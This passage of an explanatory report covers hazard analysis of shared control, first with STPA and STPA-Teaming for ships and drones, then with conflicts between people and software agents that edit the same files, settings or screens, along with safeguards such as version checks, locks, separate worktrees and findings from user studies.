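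The analysis has four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a grounding. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they receive. Next they identify the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. Finally they work out how those circumstances could arise.

For the third step, the University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* gives the four standard prompts. A command may cause a hazard if the controller does not give it, if the controller gives it, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. No command is unsafe in itself, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out in applying STPA to artificial intelligence, so the description includes the circumstances. For example, "hard to port" is harmless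 in open water but dangerous beside a quay on the port side.

The fourth step covers why a controller might give an unsafe command, perhaps because it has wrong information, and why a safe command might not reach the effector or take effect. The second happened on the *Aratere*, where the helmsperson's command to turn to port was correct but the steering system never passed it to the rudders.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example of a problem that a search for faulty components would not find, because nothing is broken. Software proposes plans for a fleet of drones, and a human operator approves them. An approval is unsafe if it comes so late that the plan no longer suits the mission. One possible cause is that the software updates the plan too often, so the operator is always reviewing a new version and never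 finishes.

Analysts can apply ordinary STPA to shared control. The thesis *Safety in US Air Force Tandem Seat Pilot Training Applying STAMP Processes* (2022) used it to study conflicts of control authority between an instructor and a student in the same aircraft. But the standard prompts deal with one controller's command at a time, so an analyst has to think of a possible conflict first and then write the other party's command into the circumstances.

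### Adding the second controller

Kopeikin developed STPA-Teaming, an extension of STPA, to make this part of the analysis systematic. It covers nine features of teamwork, which Kopeikin and colleagues call collaborative dynamics. The feature closest to the accidents described here is shared authority, in which more than one controller has authority over the same process. Two others are the transfer of authority from one controller to another and changes in how authority is divided during operation.

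In three more dynamics, controllers coordinate directly as peers, keep their understanding of the situation aligned, or help each other complete a control loop. The last three cover changes in who commands whom, who belongs to the team and who can communicate with whom. Kopeikin and colleagues looked for the nine dynamics in 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of the dynamics than systems already in use, although the sample was not representative.

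The analysis then considers the controllers' commands together. Suppose two controllers can each give two commands. Each of them may or may not give each command, which makes four yes-or-no choices:

number of combinations = 2^(controllers × commands) = 2^(2 × 2) = 16

The analysts ask whether each combination would be dangerous in some circumstances. A second list covers timing, because a combination can be harmless once it is established but dangerous during the few seconds in which it comes about. For the same two controllers and two commands, Kopeikin and colleagues list eight orderings, such as one controller starting its command before the other starts a different one, or stopping before the other starts.

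### A ship with two sources of rudder orders

An invented example of a ship shows how the analysis leads from a combination to a design requirement. The helmsman and the autopilot can each order port or starboard rudder, and the steering gear adds their orders together. A rock lies directly ahead, with deep water on both sides.

Seven of the 16 combinations have one party ordering port and starboard at once. The controls do not allow this, so the analyst can remove them. Nine remain:

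| | Autopilot gives no order | Autopilot orders port | Autopilot orders starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helmsman gives no order** | Unsafe: nobody turns the ship | Safe | Safe |
| **Helmsman orders port** | Safe | Safe | Unsafe: the orders cancel |
| **Helmsman orders starboard** | Safe | Unsafe: the orders cancel | Safe |

An analyst who checked each command separately would find nothing wrong with an order to turn to port or an order to turn to starboard, since either would take the ship clear of the rock. The danger arises only when the two are combined, as happened when a robot averaged two safe paths around a pillar.

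The next step is to ask how the helmsman could order port while the autopilot orders starboard. He may believe that the autopilot is off. The autopilot may have reached a waypoint and begun a programmed turn, with no sensor to detect that he is moving the wheel. There is also no rule for whose order takes priority when the two differ.

Each cause leads to a requirement. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, provides sentence patterns for writing them, such as "Controller X shall not provide command Y when E". Others set a time limit for starting or stopping a command. For this ship, the results could be:

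| Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The helmsman believes the autopilot is off | The display beside the wheel shall show which control is ordering the rudder |
| The autopilot does not measure the wheel | The autopilot shall stop ordering rudder within one second after the wheel moves more than 5° |
| No rule ranks the two orders | The steering gear shall not add the autopilot's order when it opposes the wheel |

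The analyst then has to check the requirements against the same lists. Under the second requirement, somebody who leans on the wheel could accidentally switch the autopilot off. If the helmsman does not notice, neither he nor the autopilot is steering, which is the unsafe combination in the top left of the grid. The same problem appears when checking the timing list, because the autopilot would stop before the helmsman had started. A further requirement could make the autopilot sound an alarm until someone confirms that he has taken over, although a busy crew may not hear it.

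The *Aratere*'s transfer rule would have done badly in this check, because it blocked an ordinary takeover when the two orders were strongly opposed.

### What the extension found

Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied STPA-Teaming to a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Neogi and colleagues explain that examining the nine dynamics in detail exposes unsafe combinations that a more general description would have hidden. The pilot and the uncrewed aircraft share tasks during the mission, so their commands can be dangerous in combination even when each one looks reasonable.

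This is encouraging, but it is not a controlled comparison. A second analysis of any system is likely to find something new, whatever the method. A fairer test would give the same system to several teams, some with the extension and some without it, and compare what they found. Even if the teams with the extension found more causes, the additional ones might be too unlikely to matter.

Others have begun to use similar methods. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) applies STPA-Teaming to an early design and identifies coordination flaws as well as possible component failures. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a different extension, STPA-Coordination, for groups of drones.

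### Choosing between the methods

Building a Petri net requires the autopilot's exact mode logic, including what triggers each mode change and what signal the pilot receives. Designers usually have this only once the software is well defined, when design changes are expensive. STPA can start from a sketch of who controls what. Its results are less precise, but they are available early enough to influence the basic division of authority.

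Both methods produce more cases as a system grows. If an autopilot has n functions that can each be on or off, it has 2^n possible states, and the pilot can hold 2^n different beliefs about which state it is in. That makes 4^n combinations of state and belief, or about a million for ten functions. Software can search many of these automatically, so the analyst's main task is to draw the net correctly.

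In STPA-Teaming, people have to judge whether a combination of commands is dangerous and in what circumstances. Two controllers with four commands each have 256 combinations, and three such controllers have 4,096. Kopeikin's procedure groups similar combinations and automates part of the search. Analysts can also rank what they find, and *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes a way to do this for electric aircraft that take off vertically. Grouping and ranking save work, but they can also remove a case that would have mattered.

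Finding the causes depends even more on the analyst. Neogi and colleagues report that users of STPA-Teaming still rely on rules of thumb to find new scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure, partly because newcomers can get stuck at this step and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

The methods also miss different conflicts. In the Petri net, pilots always know what they have done themselves. On the *Manawanui*, someone on the bridge engaged the autopilot and the officer of the watch later lost track of it. In the model, engaging it would be a shared change that left both tokens in agreement, so no conflict would appear. The model would also miss the build-up of trim at Nagoya unless the analyst had added a place for the stabiliser's position, because the net represents distinct states and not gradual movement. STPA can cover a forgotten mode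 and a slow build-up, but only if the analysts think of them.

Neither method can predict what a person will notice. The three conflicts in the simulator followed the same pattern in the net, yet two of the nine pilots who faced the level-off conflict detected it, while all ten detected the disconnection. The pilots explained that they had been busy entering instructions during the initial climb but were already watching the altimeter near 11,000 feet. An analyst could guess that workload would matter, but could not estimate how much from the net or a table of commands.

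Someone assigned to watch for a fault may still miss it. Neogi and colleagues simulated a drone delivery service in which one drone had a deteriorating battery. They varied who had which information and when the checks took place. No arrangement detected the fault perfectly, and every check added to someone's workload.

Pizziol and colleagues recommend using formal analysis and experiments together. The analysis identifies a few situations worth testing in a simulator, and the pilots' behaviour there shows how serious each one is. Neogi and colleagues add that no process will find every hazard in a complex system. They suggest introducing new arrangements in stages, starting with uses such as firefighting or hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risk also stand to benefit substantially. They also suggest collecting data that could reveal a problem before it causes an accident.

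## What happens when a person and a software agent change the same file, screen or setting?

A software agent is a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal someone has given it. Most current agents use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They can edit files, change settings and click on web pages for minutes or hours while their users keep working on the same computer. Here the effector is a file, a setting or a window, and the user and the agent can each usually replace what the other has done.

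### How an agent can erase a change it never read

A lost update happens when one party saves a file based on an old copy and so overwrites a change the other party has saved in the meantime. Suppose version 7 of a planning document contains a deadline and a budget. An agent has been assigned to raise the budget, and a person wants to postpone the deadline.

| Time | Action | Deadline in the file | Budget in the file |
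|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent reads version 7 | 3 March | 40,000 |
| 10:01 | Person changes the deadline and saves version 8 | 10 March | 40,000 |
| 10:02 | Agent changes the budget in its copy of version 7 and saves the whole file as version 9 | 3 March | 45,000 |

Both saves succeeded without an error message. The two goals were compatible, and the agent had not been told to change the deadline. But version 9 is the newest, so anyone who opens it will think 3 March is the current deadline, and the person has no reason to check a change she has already made.

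The risk grows with the time between reading and writing. If the person saves the file at random moments, once every five minutes on average, the chance that at least one save falls into the gap is:

chance = 1 − exp(−gap ÷ 5 minutes)

That is 0.7% for a gap of two seconds, 10% for 30 seconds and 63% for five minutes. An ordinary program often reads and writes within a fraction of a second, but an agent may spend minutes between the two working out what to write.

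### Checking before writing

With a version check, the agent submits the version number it started from along with its change, and the system rejects the change if the file has been updated since. In the example, the agent would have to read version 8 and try again, and both changes would survive. The system must check the version and write the file in a single operation, or the person could still save between the check and the write. On a busy file, the agent may have to redo its work several times.

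Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a looser check. Its editing tool replaces one exact passage of text with another, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference* as of September 2026. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code refused to edit a file that had changed since the agent last read it. It now generally allows the edit if the passage to be replaced still matches exactly and unambiguously, and adds a note that the file contains other changes.

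This avoids many pointless refusals, but a change elsewhere in the file can make the new passage wrong. Suppose a program stores distances in kilometres, and the agent is about to add a line at the bottom that converts them to metres. Meanwhile, the person changes the top of the file so that the program stores metres. The passage at the bottom still matches, so the edit goes through and the program multiplies metres by 1,000. The note prompts the agent to reread the file before later edits that depend on the surrounding text, but only after the faulty line has been added.

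Claude Code also has a tool that replaces a whole file without merging. Since version 2.1.228, newer models can sometimes use it on a file they have not read in that session. Anthropic says the agent uses the passage-by-passage tool for partial changes. The choice of tool matters because the deadline was lost when the whole file was replaced.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), a paper on teams of coding agents, proposes a stricter rule, under which a write is valid only if none of the files the agent has read have changed since. This would also block a quotation based on a price list that somebody updated after the agent read it, even if nobody else had touched the quotation. The rule leads to more refusals, however. If an agent has read 20 files and each has a 1% chance of changing while it works, there is an 18% chance that at least one will change, and the change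 may be irrelevant to the agent's task.

### Locks and automatic merging

A lock reserves a file for one party before any work begins. In *AgentRoom* (2026), a shared workspace for coding agents, an agent claims a file and the system rejects any other agent's claim to it. Because the system enforces the claims, it doesn't depend on agents reading and following each other's messages.

Locks are less convenient when a person shares the file with an agent. She may have to wait while the agent works, and if the agent crashes without releasing the file, someone has to notice and remove the lock. The lock protects the file only if her editor checks for it.

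*AgentRoom* also merges simultaneous writes character by character, within two seconds. Neither party has to wait or loses any typing, but the result may be something neither wrote. If a price is 10 and the person changes it to 15 while the agent changes it to 12, the merged text could read 152. Similarly, averaging two safe paths around a pillar can produce a path that hits it. *AgentRoom* checks that brackets still balance after a merge, which catches some broken code but not a wrong number.

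### Settings that change back

Palanque's 2025 position paper, *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, gives an everyday example of software overriding a person's input. When someone types "hsi", short for human-system integration, Microsoft Word changes it to "his", and the writer has to change it back.

In a restoring loop, a program continually returns a system to its stored settings. Many organisations that run websites keep the intended settings in a file, and a program called a controller compares them with the actual settings and corrects any difference. Suppose the file specifies three identical copies of a website. Traffic rises, and an engineer raises the number to six by hand. At its next check, the controller removes the three extra copies.

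The controller reverses the engineer's change to return to the declared number, just as the ship's autopilot corrects for wind to return to the set heading. She may think the new copies keep crashing, and so enter six again. For her change to last, she has to change the declared number or stop the controller.

Two programs can also undo each other's work. Strimzi (2026), which makes software for managing the Kafka messaging system, describes a case where another program modified every resource in the same group of computers. Strimzi's controller then restored its own values, which could start an endless series of updates and cause errors in other services. Two programs can continue like this until somebody reads the warnings, whereas a person would soon give up or start asking questions.

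### Recording who owns a setting

Strimzi responded by adopting Server-Side Apply, a feature of Kubernetes, which is widely used software for running programs across many computers. The feature's page in the 2026 documentation for version 1.36 explains that Kubernetes records a manager for each field, or individual setting. If somebody applies a different value to a field that another manager owns, Kubernetes rejects the change and reports a conflict. An engineer who gets this message can force her value through and become the sole manager, give up her claim to the field, or adopt the existing value and share ownership. She at least knows, before she overrides anything, that somebody else is relying on the old value.

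The protection covers the "apply" operation, but an ordinary update to the same field never fails because of a conflict. Kubernetes also strongly recommends that controllers always force changes to the objects they manage, because a program may be unable to resolve a conflict. As a result, an engineer who applies a change to a field the controller manages gets a warning, while a controller that follows this advice overwrites the engineer's changes. The usual command for viewing an object omits the ownership records unless the user asks for them.

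Ownership can also lapse during a handover. Suppose the engineer has set the number of copies to three and now wants an automatic scaler to choose it. She deletes the number from her configuration so that she won't override the scaler. If the scaler has not yet written a value, nobody owns the field, and Kubernetes resets it to the default of one copy. On a busy website that could cause an outage.

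The Kubernetes documentation suggests two ways to keep the old setting in force until the scaler sets a new one. The engineer can leave the number in place until a conflict message shows that the scaler has taken over, or assign the field to a temporary manager that holds it at three until then.

### Clicking on a screen that has changed

Some agents operate a computer by examining an image of the screen and choosing a point to click. Suppose an agent takes a screenshot in which a "Save" button is 800 pixels from the left edge, with a "Delete" button 100 pixels further right. While the agent works out its next step, the person drags the window 100 pixels to the left. The agent then clicks at 800 pixels and hits "Delete". The mouse did exactly what the agent commanded, and the next screenshot shows the result but not that the person moving the window caused it. Typing can also go wrong if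 the person switches windows, because keystrokes go to whichever window is active.

Taking a new screenshot just before each click leaves less time for the screen to change, but it slows the agent down. The agent can also identify the button itself instead of its position. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension whose agent selects an element of the web page, so it can still click the right button if the window moves. The extension highlights the element and gives the agent's reason for choosing it, and the agent goes ahead unless the user objects within five seconds. The delay gives an attentive user time to step in, but it doesn't help a user who is looking elsewhere, and it also gives the page time to change.

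Explicit takeover goes further and replaces shared control with traded control. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype that shows the agent's browser inside the prototype's own window. When the user intervenes in the browser, the agent stops, and she sees a message that she is in control and should tell the agent about any changes she makes. She knows who is acting, but the agent makes no progress in the meantime and may have to rely on her account of what changed.

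CowPilot records the user's clicks and typing while the agent is paused. A language model turns the recording into a list of actions, which is added to the agent's history. This gives the agent better information than a report from memory would. But the recording starts only when the user rejects or pauses one of the agent's actions, so a link she clicks without doing either is not recorded.

### A separate copy or a separate desktop

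Programmers often avoid collisions by giving each party its own copy of the files. Git, the most common system for recording versions of a project, can create a second working folder called a worktree. According to Anthropic's worktree documentation from around version 2.1.277 of Claude Code, the program blocks an agent working in a worktree from using its editing tools on the main folder. These checks do not track which files other commands write, so an ordinary copy command could still change the person's files unless her permission settings prevent it.

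A new worktree needs its own installation of any software the project depends on, and it lacks files that Git does not store, such as those containing local passwords, unless the user has them copied. By default, it starts from the project's shared main version, so the agent does not have changes the person has not yet shared. Afterwards, somebody has to merge the two copies. Git reports a conflict when both parties have changed the same lines, but it would not detect the mistake with kilometres and metres. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* therefore advises running tasks that share files one after another in a single session.

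OpenAI uses the same method for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Worktrees*, as of May 2026, automated Codex tasks run in separate background worktrees so that they do not conflict with the user's current work. If the project is not under version control, the tasks run directly in the project folder. People who keep letters or spreadsheets in an ordinary folder therefore get less protection than programmers do, and they have no version history to recover from.

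An agent that clicks and types can be given a separate desktop. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (last updated December 2025) describes a Windows preview feature that gives an agent its own user account and session, where it can use applications while the person works in hers. She can move her windows without affecting the agent's clicks, and the separate account makes it possible to distinguish its actions from hers, but she no longer sees it working in front of her.

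An agent on a separate desktop can still cause a lost update, because with the user's permission it can read and change everything in her Documents, Desktop, Downloads, Pictures, Music and Videos folders. Shutting down can also be a problem. If the user shuts down the PC while an agent is active, Windows may warn that "someone else is still using this PC" and that they could lose unsaved work. Microsoft lists this message as a known issue, but it is fairly accurate, since the agent is still using the PC.

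### What software can refuse or undo

Most of these safeguards depend on a file staying unchanged while an agent rereads it, so rejecting a write usually causes only a delay. A vehicle, however, may keep moving in the meantime. The ship *Aratere* kept turning towards the shore while its steering system rejected the helmsperson's order.

Software can also keep old versions. If the person notices the wrong deadline, she can look up version 8 and put the right date back. But restoring all of version 8 would erase the agent's new budget, which is another lost update. For this reason, Palanque includes collaborative undo, which has to account for more than one party's changes, among the basic mechanisms such systems need.

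Other actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Magentic-UI sorts the agent's possible actions by whether they are always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For a click, which could do almost anything, a language model decides whether to ask for approval. But half of the 12 people who tried the system thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, and a user who approves many trivial requests may stop reading them.

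Vehicles also have an advantage, because a driver can feel a motor turning the wheel against her. A person typing in a document feels nothing when an agent rewrites a paragraph two pages later. She can learn of the change only by sight or sound, and she may miss it if she is busy.

### Seeing what the other party is doing

Designers of groupware, software that lets several people work together, faced this problem long before there were AI agents. Dourish and Bellotti (1992) described awareness as an understanding of other people's activities that provides a context for one's own. Gutwin and Greenberg (2002) used the term workspace awareness for up-to-date knowledge of how others are interacting with a shared workspace, including who is there, what they are doing and where. People working around a table get most of this knowledge by watching each other's hands and the objects being moved.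 Shared editors provide similar cues with named, coloured cursors. An agent that changes a file directly may show no cursor, and it can replace ten pages at once.

Workspace awareness is close to one half of mutual awareness, the person's awareness of the agent. Palanque applies groupware research to partly autonomous systems and argues that a collaboration can be described in the same way whether a participant is a person or a program. When the parties work at the same time from different places, their tools should show each one's presence, activity and status. When they work at different times, tracking versions becomes critical. But people predict what others will do by imagining what they think and want, which is harder with a machine. Palanque therefore argues that an automated system should share extra information about its state and behaviour. The paper proposes a framework but does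 not test it.

Some prototypes build this information into the document itself. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025) describes an editor in which writers can see which tasks their co-writers have given to AI agents. The agents reply in comments, which don't overwrite anybody's text, but a person has to read each one and decide what to do with it. The writers treated the profiles that defined an agent as personal territory, but the agents and their output as shared. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document in which a scientific researcher and an agent can both edit a plan and carry out its steps. The plan shows who is responsible for each step and how far the work has got, so each can see what the other has done and is going to do.

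### What studies of people and agents have found

Huq, Wang and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from a benchmark of realistic websites. Three of the researchers acted as the users, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have since outperformed.

| | Tasks completed | Average steps by the person | Average steps by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 0 |
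| Together | 95% | 1.1 | 6.4 |

The person's help nearly doubled the agent's success rate and took little effort. The pair's advantage over a person working alone is less certain, because six percentage points is fewer than two of the 27 tasks, and the users knew the system well. With a much weaker model, the pair completed 81% of the tasks, fewer than the person completed alone, and the person still took almost half of the steps.

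A larger study from the same group shows when people step in. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with CowPilot, half of them chosen by the participants. People intervened to correct mistakes, to add preferences they had not thought to mention, and to deal with pages the agent could not operate. Some also took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they might not be able to reverse. (The published figures for the people's share of the steps are inconsistent, and range from about a sixth to a third.)

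The participants fell into four groups. Some rarely intervened, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some intervened often and alternated with the agent, and some made brief corrections and consistently handed control back. The researchers then trained models to predict when a user would step in, and users rated a live agent with this ability 36.8% more useful. An agent that can predict an intervention could pause before the person has to interrupt it, although it would sometimes pause unnecessarily.

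In the Magentic-UI study, twelve people used the system for an hour and supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which appears to describe the same sessions, adds that they worked for a large technology company. The participants gave the system an average usability score of 74.6 out of 100, but only five wanted to use it frequently.

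Three participants were disappointed that the agent had not taken up their changes to its plan, and one of them felt that "it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four found it easy to return to a task and understand what had happened in the meantime, while two found it difficult. These small interview counts show that such problems occur, but not how common they are. They also show a difficulty with running agents in the background, which many participants said they would prefer, because a user who watches an agent less has to reconstruct more of what it did before she can safely change anything it has been working on.

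In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao and colleagues (2025) let people and agents act at any time instead of taking turns. In sessions with real users, the best collaborative agents produced better results than fully autonomous ones in 86% of comparisons for travel planning, 74% for analysing tables and 66% for writing about related research. But the researchers found communication failures in 65% of the sessions and situational awareness failures in 40%. Both categories cover much more than overwritten work.

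None of these studies reports how often a person and an agent overwrite each other's changes or act on the same object at once. The CowPilot data could not show this because the researchers assigned every step to either the person or the agent. Developers could measure the rate for files fairly easily by counting the writes that a strict version check refuses, since the check detects every attempt to write from an outdated copy. Clicks that land on the wrong button are harder to count because the computer records them as ordinary clicks.
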